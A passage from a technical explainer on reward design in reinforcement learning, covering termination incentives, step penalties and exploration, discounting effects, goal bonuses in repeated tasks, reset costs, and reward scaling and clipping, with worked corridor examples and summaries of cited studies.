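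The lowest cost is at about θ = −0.1, where the motor pushes the pendulum back towards vertical. There is also a false optimum near zero, where the pendulum hangs down and the motor does almost nothing. An optimiser that improves θ in small steps can get stuck there, because every small change raises the cost.

Hämäläinen and colleagues then ended the episode whenever the angle exceeded 2 radians. Simulated robots are often trained in a similar way, with the episode ending when the robot falls over, and this usually speeds up learning a great deal. The change removed the old false optimum, since the pendulum could no longer hang down for long. But it created a new one at θ = 0.5, where the motor pushes the pendulum further in the direction it is already leaning, which ends the episode and stops the penalties.

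The best value of θ still balances the pendulum, so more exploration or a better starting point could fix this failure. Neither would help in the corridor with c = 6, where even a perfect learner would jump into the pit.

### Alive bonuses and penalties for failure

Hämäläinen and colleagues found that they could reduce the new false optimum by adding an *alive bonus* (a constant reward for every step before termination) or a penalty at termination.

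An alive bonus is a positive reward for each step, so its effect depends on its sum with the step penalty. In the corridor with c = 6, a bonus of 2 leaves a net penalty of 4 per step, which is below the threshold of 5, so the learner goes to the goal. A bonus of 7 leaves a net reward of 1 per step, and without discounting the learner does best to walk back and forth forever. An alive bonus suits tasks such as balancing or walking, where the aim is to keep the episode going. In a task with a goal, it works only if the designer can keep the net step reward within the right range.

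A failure penalty of any size won't make the learner prolong the episode, provided that the learner can avoid failing. In the corridor, the penalty p must exceed 4c − G, which is 14 when c = 6. The required penalty grows with the distance to the goal, so the designer needs some idea of how long the task can take. With discounting, a penalty of at least c/(1 − γ) ensures that failing is never better than carrying on, because the step penalties of even an endless run add up to no more than that.

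This assumes that the designer can tell bad endings from good ones. A penalty of the right size at every ending, good or bad, would exactly cancel the step penalty, but it would also remove the incentive to finish quickly.

Hämäläinen and colleagues suggest combining early termination with non-negative rewards by default. They convert each cost x into a reward of e^(−x), which lies between 0 and 1. The agent then gives up future reward if it ends the episode, and there is no bonus or penalty to tune. But this method treats every ending as a failure, so it would produce survival bias in a task with a goal. In their pendulum experiments, the conversion also made the search for a good sequence of torques less efficient.

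### Giving endings a value of their own

Kostrikov and colleagues trace both biases in imitation learning to the assumption that nothing after termination has any value. They fix this by learning a reward for the absorbing state too. They add a number to each state's description that is 1 after the episode has ended and 0 before, so that the discriminator can learn whether the expert tends to end up in the absorbing state. If r is the learned reward for that state, the return for the move that reaches it is the reward for the move plus γr/(1 − γ). In practice, they found that using this formula directly was much less stable than learning the value step by step.

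The method assumes that all endings are alike, and Jena and colleagues tested it on tasks where they are not. In one, the learner must open a red door and then a blue one, but the episode ends as soon as the blue door opens, even if the red one is still closed. Success and failure lead to the same absorbing state, so both earn its reward. With γ = 0.99, a learned reward of 0.5 per step in that state adds up to a discounted total of 49.5, which can easily outweigh the rewards for copying the expert's few moves.

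In the tasks with several possible endings, both this method and the negative formula learned poor policies. The comparison used only three training runs per setting, and it tested Jena and colleagues' own version of the method, which learned only from new experience, whereas the original also reuses old experience. Still, the weakness follows from the design. Separate absorbing states for success and failure would address it, but someone would have to label each ending as a success or a failure.

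Adding an absorbing state with a reward of zero changes nothing when the reward is hand-written, because termination already means zero reward from then on. It can help when a program learns the reward from people's preferences between clips. Knox and colleagues let clips continue past the end of an episode and fixed the reward there at zero. Two clips of equal length may then contain different numbers of steps before termination, so a constant added to the reward for each of those steps no longer cancels out, and the preferences provide some evidence about it. This assumes that people treat the time after termination as worth nothing. In the experiments, the best score in each state moved closer to its correct value of zero but did not reach it. Knox and colleagues warn that an arbitrary incentive to seek or avoid termination often remains.

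### Rewards that can take either sign

Jena and colleagues propose a *neutral* reward, log D − log(1 − D), which is positive for moves that look like the expert's and negative for the rest. If a perfect discriminator gives R for the expert's moves and −R for all others, then one move from the goal, finishing is worth R. Looping is worth −R + γR − γ²R + … = −R/(1 + γ), and ending the episode early with a wrong move is worth −R, so finishing is always better than either.

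Real discriminators are less balanced than this, especially at the start of training. Kostrikov and colleagues observed that an untrained learner's moves are easy to recognise, so the same formula gives mostly negative rewards at first. Learners then often end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

That may explain the results in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021), which compared eight reward formulas on six simulated control tasks. On a scale where good imitation scores about 1, the neutral reward scored almost zero on three walking and hopping tasks (Ant, Hopper and Walker2d) and only 0.32 on another walking task, BipedalWalker. The positive formula, −log(1 − D), scored above 0.9 on all six tasks.

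Kostrikov and colleagues had already noted that the positive formula works well when the aim is to survive, though Wang presents this result as a conflict with their findings. In the three tasks where the neutral reward scored near zero, an episode ends early if the robot falls, so survival bias helps the learner. But a positive sign was not enough by itself, as a reward of e^D, which is never below 1, failed on Ant and did badly on Walker2d. Wang suspects that it gives too much reward for moves that look nothing like the expert's.

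On the last two of the six tasks, HalfCheetah and Reacher, all eight formulas scored between 0.88 and 1.11, whatever their sign. Every episode of these tasks lasts the same number of steps, so adding a constant to the reward cannot change the best policy. Many researchers who learn rewards from preferences make all their episodes equally long, and Knox and colleagues suggest that problems with termination may be part of the reason. The drawback is that a robot that falls over early spends the rest of the episode on the ground, generating experience that early termination is meant to cut out.

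## Per-step penalties and the speed of learning

A step penalty can make failure attractive, but it can also help a learner find the goal much faster. In *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Koenig and Simmons (1993) studied Q-learning in tasks where every move has a fixed result and the learner starts with no knowledge. Earlier work had concluded that the time to find the goal could grow exponentially with the number of states unless the algorithm was extended. Koenig and Simmons showed that polynomial time is enough if the designer either penalises every step or changes the initial values. They gave a fuller treatment in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (1996).

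### Finding the goal for the first time

The analysis compares two reward functions. One gives 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for any other move. The other gives −1 for every move, with no bonus for reaching the goal. With discounting, the shortest route is best under both. The learner is greedy, its Q-values start at zero, and its learning rate is 1, which is safe because there is no noise. The measure is the number of moves the learner makes before it first reaches the goal.

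If only reaching the goal is rewarded and the value table starts at zero, every value stays at zero until the learner first reaches the goal. Until then, the table holds no record of what the learner has tried, so the learner can at best choose actions at random. Replaying stored experience doesn't help either, because all the stored rewards are zero.

*Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (Koenig, 1997) calculates how long a random walk can take to reach a goal. In a row of n cells, one action moves the learner forward and the other sends it back to the start, where it can only move forward. A random walk then needs 3 · 2^(n−2) − 2 moves on average to reach the far end, which is 766 moves for ten cells and 786,430 for twenty. Smaller setbacks can also cause long delays. If two of the three actions in each cell between the ends move the learner back one cell and the third moves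 it forward one, the average for ten cells is 2,017 moves.

With the step penalty, the number of moves is at most proportional to e · d, where e is the number of state-action pairs and d is the longest distance from any state to the goal. This assumes the learner can reach the goal from every state. Since d is less than n, and e is at most n² in any task without duplicate actions, the bound grows no faster than n³. In the row of ten cells, the learner needs only 67 moves even if it breaks every tie in favour of going back to the start.

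The advantage is smaller in corridors and ordinary grids, where the learner can undo any move with another. Koenig shows that the average time for a random walk in these settings also grows no faster than n³. In the six-cell corridor, a random walk takes 30 moves on average, while the direct route takes five.

### Why tried actions look worse

A few updates in the corridor show how the penalty directs the search. Let c = 1, with no extra penalty for hitting the wall, no discounting and a learning rate of 1. Every entry starts at zero, and the learner goes left when two entries tie. The goal bonus doesn't affect these updates, because the learner has not yet reached the goal.

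| Move | Cell | Action | New entry for that action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Left, into the wall | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| 2 | 0 | Right | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| 3 | 1 | Left | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| 4 | 0 | Left, into the wall | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| 5 | 0 | Right | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| 6 | 1 | Right | −1 + 0 = −1 |

After the first move, going left in cell 0 has a value of −1, while going right still has a value of zero, so the learner goes right. Likewise, after the learner has tried going left in cell 1, it goes right there. At move 4 it bumps into the wall again, because both values in cell 0 are then −1, but this lowers the value of going left to −2. The learner reaches the goal on move 15, even though it went left at every tie. Without the penalty, the same learner would bump into the wall forever.

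### Optimistic initial values

The penalty has this effect because zero is too high an estimate when every move costs something. Suppose that all entries start at k and every move has a reward of r. The first update of an entry changes it from k to r + γk, which is lower than k only if

k > r/(1 − γ).

The right-hand side is the return from never finishing. When only reaching the goal is rewarded, r is 0, so a table that starts at zero is already at the threshold and the update doesn't change it. With a step penalty of 1 and γ = 0.9, the threshold is −10, so entries that start at zero fall.

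If the entries start at −20 instead, the advantage disappears. The first bump into the wall raises the entry for going left from −20 to −19, so going left looks better than going right. The learner keeps bumping into the wall while the entry climbs towards −10.

Without discounting, a penalty of −1 per step makes tried actions look worse than untried ones whatever the common starting value k, because each update moves a tried action's value towards k − 1. But low starting values can still keep the learner from finding a shorter route once it has found the goal. If it knows a ten-step route, worth −10, and its untried actions start at −20, it may never discover a five-step route.

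A designer can get the same benefit without a step penalty by starting the table entries higher. With a goal reward of 1, γ = 0.9 and entries that start at 1, the first update lowers an entry to 0.9, so the learner turns to actions it has not tried, as it does with a step penalty. Koenig proves the same n³ bound for this case. If the entries start at 1/γ, the learner makes the same moves as one with a step penalty and a table of zeros, as long as both break ties the same way.

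The bound applies only to tasks without randomness. Koenig points out that in a random task, a few unlucky results can push the estimate for a good action below its true value. A greedy learner then avoids the action and never corrects the estimate, so it also needs to explore deliberately. In some random tasks, even the best policy takes exponentially long to reach the goal, and no choice of reward can prevent that.

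Neural networks that estimate Q-values usually start with outputs near zero, so the sign of the rewards largely determines whether the initial estimates are optimistic. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, argue that adding a constant b to every reward has the same effect as lowering the initial values by b/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a step penalty of 0.1 therefore has the same effect as raising them by 10. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) gives the same explanation for why lower rewards help exploration when training a network to adjust another algorithm's settings as it runs.

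Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which the only reward is at the goal, in the opposite corner. Subtracting a constant from every reward made Q-learning much faster, and it also did better than a method that gives the learner a bonus for reaching rarely visited states. The learner discovers such a bonus only after trying an action, whereas an optimistic value makes the action attractive before the first try.

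Adding a positive constant to every reward has the opposite effect, making untried actions look worse than familiar ones. Sun and colleagues found this useful when a program learns only from a fixed set of recorded experience. Such a program cannot test untried actions, so it would not correct an overestimate of their value.

A constant step penalty is exactly equivalent to raising the initial values only if the penalty continues after termination. Otherwise, it also gives the agent an incentive to end the episode early. Raising the initial values encourages exploration without adding this incentive.

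### The action gap

A step penalty can also make the best action easier to identify. The *action gap* in a state is the difference in value between the best action and the second-best. If the gap is small, a small error in the value estimates can make the wrong action look better.

*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* compares three rewards on a chain of 60 states with γ = 0.95. The learner starts at the left end and has to reach the right end, 59 moves away. The action gaps are:

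- about 0.0024 with a reward of 1 at the goal;
- about 0.0485 with a penalty of 1 per step;
- about 0.0509 with both.

These numbers match the gap at the left end if moving left there only wastes a step. A goal reward of 1 is worth 0.95^59, or about 0.0485, from that distance. One step of delay reduces this by 5%, or 0.0024. With a step penalty, the same delay adds one more penalty at the end of the run, also weighted by 0.0485. With both rewards, the total loss is the sum of the two.

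For each reward, the paper counts how often the learner prefers the correct action during training. It predicts from the gaps and a related measure that the penalty alone and the combination will perform about equally well, and that both will outperform the goal reward alone. The learning curves confirm this.

But this comparison does not show that the gap is responsible, because the step penalty also makes the initial values optimistic. Replacing the step penalty with a goal reward of 20 would leave the gap unchanged, because every value would rise by 20. However, a greedy learner whose table starts at zero would still wander at random until it first reached the goal, which would take 3,540 moves on average if moving left at the left end has no effect. The paper allows only rewards between −1 and 1, so it does not test this case.

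Another of its experiments supports the importance of the gap more directly. It compared two rewards that were non-zero in every state of the chain, one of which was chosen to have a gap close to zero. The learner did much worse with the near-zero gap.

A larger step penalty is not always better, though. The paper also uses the textbook grid with slippery moves, where the usual rewards are −0.04 per step, +1 at the goal and −1 at the bad exit. Optimising the rewards for a large action gap gave −0.0223, +0.6119 and −1 instead. Over 100,000 steps, Q-learning preferred the correct action 88,364 times with these rewards and 83,666 times with the usual ones. The better rewards have a smaller step penalty, even in proportion to the goal bonus.

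### Step penalties and resetting

*Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2026) provides indirect evidence that step penalties help neural networks explore too. The paper uses MountainCar, a standard task in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. It also uses a harder version that extends the valley on the side away from the goal, which gives the car more room to wander without reaching it.

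The learner was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values. At each step of training, the program returned the car to the start with a small fixed probability, but kept what the network had learned. With a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, moderate reset rates sped up learning in the harder valley because the car reached the goal more often. Very frequent resets interrupted the car before it could build up speed.

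With a penalty of 1 per step, resetting made little difference in the harder valley, and the highest reset rates slowed learning slightly. In the standard valley, resetting did not help with either reward. Zhou and colleagues conclude that finding the goal was no longer the main difficulty once every step carried a penalty. We would expect this with optimistic initial values, since the estimates for familiar parts of the valley fall while the car is still searching.

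However, the experiment was not designed to compare the rewards. Zhou and colleagues tuned the network's learning rate and exploration separately for each reward, and the learning rate was 40 times higher with the step penalty. The results therefore show that resetting adds little to a step penalty in this task, but not how much the penalty itself speeds up learning.

Resetting can also help when the learner already reaches the goal often enough. Zhou and colleagues trained a Q-learner that moved entirely at random on a large open grid with a reward only at the goal. Resetting sped up its learning by more than it sped up a random walker's search. The runs that still reached the goal were shorter and more direct, so value spread back to the start in fewer episodes.

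### When every run has the same return

Q-learning can use a constant penalty before it has ever reached the goal, because it updates the value of each action separately. A simple policy-gradient method can't, because it learns by comparing whole runs. It changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄) · ∇ log P(run i),

where Rᵢ is the return of run i, R̄ is the average return of the batch, and ∇ log P(run i) is the change in the parameters that would make that run more likely.

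Suppose the penalty is 1 per step, the time limit is 200 steps and no run reaches the goal. Every return is then −200, so the difference between each return and the average is zero and the policy does not change. Discounting makes no difference, because all the runs still have the same return. Leaving out the average gives every run a weight of −200. The policy then changes, but only by random noise with an expected value of zero, because the probabilities of all runs must add up to 1.

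A single success changes this. If one run in a batch of 100 reaches the goal after 50 steps, the average return is −198.5. The successful run then has a weight of +148.5, and each of the others has a weight of −1.5.

A step penalty and a goal bonus are equally uninformative until the first success. After that, the step penalty is more informative because it gives different returns to runs that reach the goal in 50 and 150 steps, whereas an undiscounted bonus gives them the same return.

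### Robots that learn from a constant penalty

Many practical systems combine the two approaches, using estimated Q-values to help train a policy. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) used one such method, Soft Actor-Critic, to test whether robots can learn from only a reward of −1 per step. They call tasks with this reward *minimum-time* tasks because, without discounting, the best policy reaches the goal as soon as possible.

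In simulation, an arm with two joints had to move its fingertip to a target. Vasan and colleagues compared three versions of the task:

- a guiding reward, with a penalty equal to the distance from the target and a reward of 1 for each step inside it;
- a contact reward, with 1 for each step inside the target and 0 elsewhere;
- a penalty of 1 per step until the fingertip came almost to rest on the target, which ended the episode.

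The step penalty was the slowest of the three to learn from, and its results varied most between runs, while the guiding reward was the fastest. But the step penalty produced the best final policies. They reached the target about three times as fast in the easier version of the task, which had a larger target, and about twice as fast in the harder one. They also stayed on the target longer. In the harder version, they even earned more of the guiding reward than the policies trained to maximise it.

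The three versions differ in more than the reward. Only the minimum-time task required the arm to come almost to rest, which may explain why its policies were better at staying on the target. The other two also had fixed episodes of 1,000 steps. So the experiment is good evidence for the minimum-time design as a whole, but it can't show how much of the improvement comes from the penalty.

Vasan and colleagues counted how many times the arm reached the goal in 20,000 steps with an untrained policy, and found that learning went better when this number was higher. They settled on ten arrivals as a rule of thumb. The method learned from random batches of 256 stored steps, so at that rate about one batch in eight would contain an arrival at the goal.

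How often an untrained policy reaches the goal depends on the time limit. A longer limit gives the robot more time to find the goal, but also lets it waste more time in unhelpful positions. On a real Franka robot arm, an untrained policy reached the goal about 13 times in 20,000 steps with a limit of three or six seconds, but fewer than eight times with a limit of 30 seconds.

Vasan and colleagues therefore treat the time limit as a setting to tune for faster learning. They can do this because, in their design, running out of time does not end the episode, so the robot cannot escape the penalties that way. The program moves the robot to a new starting position, keeps the same goal and continues to count penalties, adding one for the time the reset takes. If the limit is 100 steps and each reset adds a penalty of 20, a robot that runs out of time three times and then succeeds in 25 steps has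 a return of −385.

Zhou and colleagues found that learning speed can be sensitive to the choice of time limit. On their open grid, resets at fixed intervals, which work much like a time limit, gave a larger maximum speed-up than resets at random times. But fixed resets helped over a narrower range of intervals, because an interval that is too short cuts off every run that would have taken longer.

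Vasan and colleagues then trained four real robots, two arms and two small wheeled robots, to reach a target using camera images. They chose time limits under which the untrained robots reached the target more than ten times per 20,000 steps on average. All four learned from the constant penalty, in 60,000 to 160,000 steps. The longest training took about four and a half hours of robot movement, not counting resets and battery charging. On the two arms, policies trained with the step penalty were again faster and stayed on the target longer than policies trained with a guiding reward, but the difference in speed was much smaller than in simulation.

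## Goal bonuses, discounting and repeated tasks

Those robots learned from a step penalty alone, with no goal bonus. The penalty already gives the learner a reason to finish. In an undiscounted task where every run ends at the goal, a bonus would not change the best policy, because it adds the same amount to every return. In the six-cell corridor, for example, each step back lowers the return by 2c whether G is 10 or 1,000.

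The size of the bonus matters when an episode can end without the learner reaching the goal. In the corridor with a pit, for example, a larger bonus can make walking to the goal better than jumping into the pit. The size can also matter when rewards are discounted or when the task restarts each time the learner reaches the goal.

### When the goal is not worth reaching

Georgiev and colleagues show that discounting can make the best policy miss a goal that it could reach. Their example is a corridor with the same six cells and no bonus, where a move from cell x costs x + 1. Walking from cell 0 to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Pushing against the wall in cell 0 costs only 1 per step but goes on forever, so its undiscounted cost is infinite. With discounting, pushing against the wall is cheaper if

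1/(1 − γ) < 1 + 2γ + 3γ² + 4γ³ + 5γ⁴,

which holds for any γ between 0 and about 0.916.

At γ = 0.9, for example, the discounted return is −10 for staying at the wall and −11.43 for walking to the goal. Going back to the wall is also better from cell 1, with a return of −11 instead of −11.59. From cell 2, however, walking to the goal is better, so a designer who tests the policy only from the middle of the corridor will miss the problem.

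A goal bonus can fix this. The agent receives it on the fifth move from cell 0, so it has a weight of γ⁴ there. At γ = 0.9, any bonus above about 2.2 makes the goal worth reaching from there. At γ = 0.5, the bonus has to be more than 25.

Georgiev and colleagues also prove a general result: if a task has both a route to the goal and a loop that avoids it, some combination of positive costs and γ makes the best discounted policy go round a loop forever. This shows that the failure is possible, but not how common it is. They are sceptical of relying on a γ close to 1 to avoid this failure.

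In a deterministic task, however, a γ close enough to 1 always makes reaching the goal the best policy. Suppose every move carries a penalty of at least m, and the smallest total penalty on any route to the goal is L. A run that never ends has a discounted penalty of at least m/(1 − γ), while discounting cannot raise the total for the route to the goal above L. The best policy therefore reaches the goal whenever γ is above 1 − m/L, which is about 0.933 in this corridor. But the designer needs a rough estimate of L before training.

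A high γ can also make learning harder. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, trained simulated robots on tasks that never end. In one, a humanoid robot walks and starts again whenever it falls. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 on this task reduced the four learning methods' advantage over random actions by 42% to 75%. But the higher γ greatly helped two of the methods on a swimming task.

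Even when the best policy reaches the goal, discounting can change the route it takes. A route with penalties of 5 and then 1 has a lower total than one with penalties of 1 and then 5.5. With γ = 0.8, the discounted totals are 5.8 and 5.4, so the best policy takes the second route, even though its undiscounted total is higher.

### Constant penalties and distant goals

If every step has the same penalty, discounting never makes a reachable goal not worth reaching in a deterministic task. Getting there in T steps costs c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), which is always less than the c/(1 − γ) that a run without end costs. The difference is

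cγ^T/(1 − γ).

This margin shrinks quickly as the goal gets further away. With c = 1, it is:

| Steps to the goal | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.2 | 82 | 980 |
| 200 | 0.0007 | 13 | 819 |

With γ = 0.95 and a goal 200 steps away, reaching the goal and never finishing both have a value of about −20. An error of 0.01% in the value estimates is enough to hide the difference. The best policy still reaches the goal, but a learner that estimates values with a neural network may never find that policy.

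Adding a goal bonus of 19 doubles the margin in this case, to 0.0014, but moving the goal 14 steps further away roughly halves it again. A larger bonus can offset only a limited increase in distance, because the margin grows linearly with the bonus but shrinks exponentially with distance.

The bonus also does not change which policy is best here. If the goal is the only way to end an episode, a run of T steps returns

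−c/(1 − γ) + γ^T · [c/(1 − γ) + G/γ].

Only γ^T depends on what the learner does, so the best policy maximizes expected γ^T, whatever the size of G. In a deterministic task, that policy takes the shortest route.

When outcomes are random, discounting can make a bad gamble optimal. Suppose one action reaches the goal immediately half the time and otherwise drops the learner into a pit with no exit, where the step penalties continue. With γ = 0.95 and T the number of steps to the goal, the gamble has an expected γ^T of 0.475. A safe 15-step route has 0.463, so gambling is optimal, and no goal bonus can change that. Without discounting, the gamble has an expected return of −∞ and the safe route is best.

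### A robot that waited

In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) found that discounting could also affect when a robot moves. They trained a four-legged robot in simulation to reach a target 1 to 5 metres away within six seconds. The robot earned the task reward only in the last second, and earned more the closer it was to the target. It also received penalties throughout the episode for things such as motor torque, collisions and abrupt changes of action, and these were larger when it walked than when it stood still.

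The robot received no extra reward for arriving early, and discounting made late penalties count for less than early ones. It therefore learned to stand still until the last moment and then run to the target.

A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a robot must cover a fixed distance in 300 steps, and its penalty at each step is the square of its speed. Without discounting, the robot should move at a constant speed. With discounting, its best speed at step t is proportional to 1/γ^t, so with γ = 0.99 it should finish about 20 times as fast as it starts. A larger goal reward would make no difference, because the robot earns the same reward however it varies its speed, as long as it arrives in time.

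Rudin and colleagues wanted to minimise energy use without discounting, but their learning method needed a γ below 1 to be stable. They penalised the robot by 1 for each step on which it moved slower than 0.1 metres per second while more than half a metre from the target. This counteracts the incentive to stand still, although a robot could avoid the penalty by moving slightly faster than the threshold.

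Rudin and colleagues did not reward early arrival because a robot that must reach the target as soon as possible tends to move aggressively, which is dangerous on real hardware. Giving the task reward only at the end left the robot free to slow down or take a detour. Robots trained this way succeeded at least 95% of the time on stairs with 40-centimetre steps and on gaps 1.2 metres wide. Robots given the same task reward at every time step managed only 20-centimetre steps and 65-centimetre gaps. However, the researchers did not further tune the version with rewards at every time step, so the comparison may exaggerate the difference.

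### How large a bonus a repeated task allows

A delivery robot makes repeated deliveries. Georgiev and colleagues model such a task as an endless run in which the robot receives a bonus B each time it reaches the goal, then returns to the start. The aim is to minimise the average cost per step. A route that costs L and takes S steps, including the return to the start, has an average cost per step of (L − B)/S.

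Let L₀ and S₀ be the cost and length of the route that is cheapest for a single run. This route is also the best one to repeat if, for every other route to the goal,

(L₀ − B)/S₀ ≤ (L − B)/S.

Multiplying out gives B · (S₀ − S) ≤ S₀L − SL₀. The limits on the bonus are then:

- for a shorter route, B ≤ (S₀L − SL₀)/(S₀ − S);
- for a longer route, B ≥ (SL₀ − S₀L)/(S − S₀);
- for a loop that avoids the goal and costs a per step, B ≥ L₀ − aS₀.

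Suppose the cheapest route takes 10 steps and costs 10. A shortcut takes 5 steps but costs 20, perhaps because it crosses rough ground, and a loop that never reaches the goal costs 0.5 per step. The average costs are:

| Bonus | Cheapest route | Shortcut | Loop | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | Loop |
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | Cheapest route |
| 40 | −3 | −4 | 0.5 | Shortcut |

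When the task repeats, the 10-step route is best only if the goal bonus is between 5 and 30. If the bonus is below 5, the robot does best to avoid the goal forever. If it is above 30, the robot should take the shortcut, because collecting the bonus twice as often outweighs the extra penalty. In a single undiscounted run, the 10-step route is better than the shortcut whatever the size of the bonus.

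A slow route can raise the lower limit on the bonus. If the robot could also reach the goal in 20 steps with a total penalty of 11, the bonus would have to be at least 9. With a bonus of 6, the net penalty averages 0.25 per step on the slow route and 0.4 on the 10-step route. The robot would do better to take the slow route because it delays the penalty for the next delivery.

If no step has a negative cost, the bonus B = L₀ always works. The lowest-cost route then has an average cost of zero, and no other route or loop can have a lower average. But to set this bonus, the designer must know L₀ in advance, which means having already solved most of the problem.

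Georgiev and colleagues start from the same comparison of averages, but their formula for the range of the bonus is wrong. It produces a dimensionless number, but the bonus should be in units of reward. In this example, the formula would limit the bonus to 0.375, which is too small for the 10-step route to beat the loop.

These limits apply only when the designer wants the robot to repeat the best single run. If a customer really pays 40 per delivery, the shortcut earns 4 per step and the 10-step route earns 3, so the robot should take the shortcut.

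### Restarting after a failure

When a simulated walking robot falls, designers often restart it and subtract a penalty, called a *reset cost*, from its reward. *RVI-SAC* (Hisaki and Ono, 2024) explains why learning from average rewards needs such restarts. If the episode ended at the fall, the robot would receive zero reward forever after, so its long-run average reward would be zero however well it had walked.

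The best reset cost is hard to guess, so Hisaki and Ono's program adjusts it during training to keep the frequency of restarts within a limit. The designer still has to choose that limit, but the limit doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards.

Wan and colleagues tested reset costs of 1 and 100. With Soft Actor-Critic, the method that Vasan and colleagues used on their robots, the higher cost reduced the humanoid robot's restarts from about 215 to 2 per 10,000 steps. The reward per step, not counting the reset cost, hardly changed. With another method, TD3, the higher cost reduced restarts from 275 to 5.5 and raised the reward per step from 6.2 to 7.8.

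The reset cost affected how well TD3 learned, as well as what it was supposed to learn. A policy that gets more reward per step and falls less often is better at either reset cost, so TD3 with the low cost had failed to find a good policy that was available to it. A higher cost did not always reduce falls. On another walking task, Soft Actor-Critic restarted more often on average with the higher cost, though the number of restarts varied widely between runs.

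### Why large rewards disrupt a neural network

In a table of Q-values, an unusually large reward changes only one entry at first. A neural network uses the same parameters to estimate the values of many states, so a large correction for one state can distort the estimates for others.

Networks usually learn values by reducing the squared error ½(V − y)², where V is the current estimate and y is the target, a new estimate computed from the latest reward. Each update is proportional to the error, so if errors are usually around 0.1, the first time the learner reaches the goal and receives a bonus of 1,000, the update will be about 10,000 times as large as usual.

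van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, point out that the effect is even stronger in the lower layers of a network. An update there is proportional to the error multiplied by the weights of the top layer. Doubling all the targets eventually doubles both, so the updates become four times as large.

One experiment tested the effect of rare large targets by training a small network to convert binary numbers into ordinary numbers. Most of the numbers were below 1,024, but every thousandth example was 65,535. Ordinary training worked best with a small learning rate, which limited the damage from the large number, but the network then learned very little from the examples in between.

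Their solution, *Pop-Art*, subtracts a running average from the targets and divides the result by a running estimate of their spread. Whenever these statistics change, it adjusts the network's last layer so that the estimates stay the same in the original units. On the binary numbers, Pop-Art allowed a learning rate ten times as high and gave much smaller errors. Normalising without adjusting the last layer also allowed the higher rate, but each large number disturbed the estimates for all the small ones.

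Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) warn in *Return-based Scaling* that the normalisation statistics must include the first large reward before the network learns from it, or the update could be enormous. This is easy to get wrong when many programs collect experience in parallel.

Fast-changing statistics can also cause problems. In the Atari video game Asterix, the score returns to zero after reaching a million, which gives the learner a single reward of −1,000,000. In Schaul and colleagues' tests, Pop-Art's performance collapsed repeatedly on this game, while their method, which uses statistics from all past experience, remained stable.

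Scale is not always a problem, however. When Schaul and colleagues trained a network with a single set of value estimates on 57 Atari games, their scaling method made no meaningful difference. They think this is mainly because Adam, the training algorithm they used, already adapts the size of its updates. Scaling helped a great deal when one network learned ten sets of estimates with different discount factors and reward scales, because the largest errors would otherwise dominate the training. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains one network on many different rewards, also reports little trouble with scale and notes that modern methods often have normalisation built in, although most of the rewards it tested were on similar scales.

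A bonus can also be hard to predict because it is rare. Rudin and colleagues found that their robot's value estimates were less reliable when the task reward came only at the end of an episode, and only if the robot had not crashed. Changing the random seed could make a training run fail. They made training more stable by collecting more experience for each update and cutting episodes from 20 seconds to 6. They also stopped counting estimated future rewards when an episode reached the time limit, since the limit was part of the task.

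### What clipping changes

*Reward clipping* replaces any reward above an upper limit with that limit, and any reward below a lower limit with that lower limit. Early programs that learned to play Atari games clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1 so that the same settings would work for every game.

Clipping rewards to [−1, 1] can change which policy is best. In the corridor with the pit, with c = 1, G = 10 and p = 10, walking from cell 0 to the goal returned 5 and jumping into the pit returned −11. After clipping, the reward for the final move into the goal falls from 9 to 1, so walking there returns −4 + 1 = −3. The reward for jumping rises from −11 to −1, which makes jumping the best choice.

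In Atari games, clipping rewards can remove the difference between large and small ones. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that if every non-zero reward is above 1, a learner with clipped rewards maximises how often it scores rather than how much. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost at least 100, but both count as 1 after clipping. When van Hasselt and colleagues replaced clipping with Pop-Art, the program learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher.

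But clipping can also help. In Time Pilot, the program with unclipped rewards learned to destroy the mothership quickly, which earned many points and took it to the next level. The program with clipped rewards shot at everything else and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that a short horizon was partly responsible, since γ was 0.99 and rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away were heavily discounted. Across all 57 games, Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32, and the median difference was close to zero.

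Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, clipped only the part of the reward that caused the extreme values. One of their tasks was to swing up a two-link pendulum and keep it upright. The reward depended on the pendulum's position, minus a penalty for the square of its speed. They compared three versions:

| Speed penalty | Longest time balanced | Mean squared error of the value estimates |
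|---|---|---|
| None | 6.87 seconds | 320 |
| Clipped | 5.72 seconds | 1,040 |
| Unclipped | 0.018 seconds | 26,500,000 |

These figures come from single training runs, but clipping also restored much of the performance when Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with five runs per setting. The pattern was the same for a robot arm. Better value estimates may not explain all of the improvement, because clipping also reduces the penalty for fast movement, which changes the task. The best results came from leaving out the speed penalty, which suggests that a designer should first check whether a term with extreme values is necessary.

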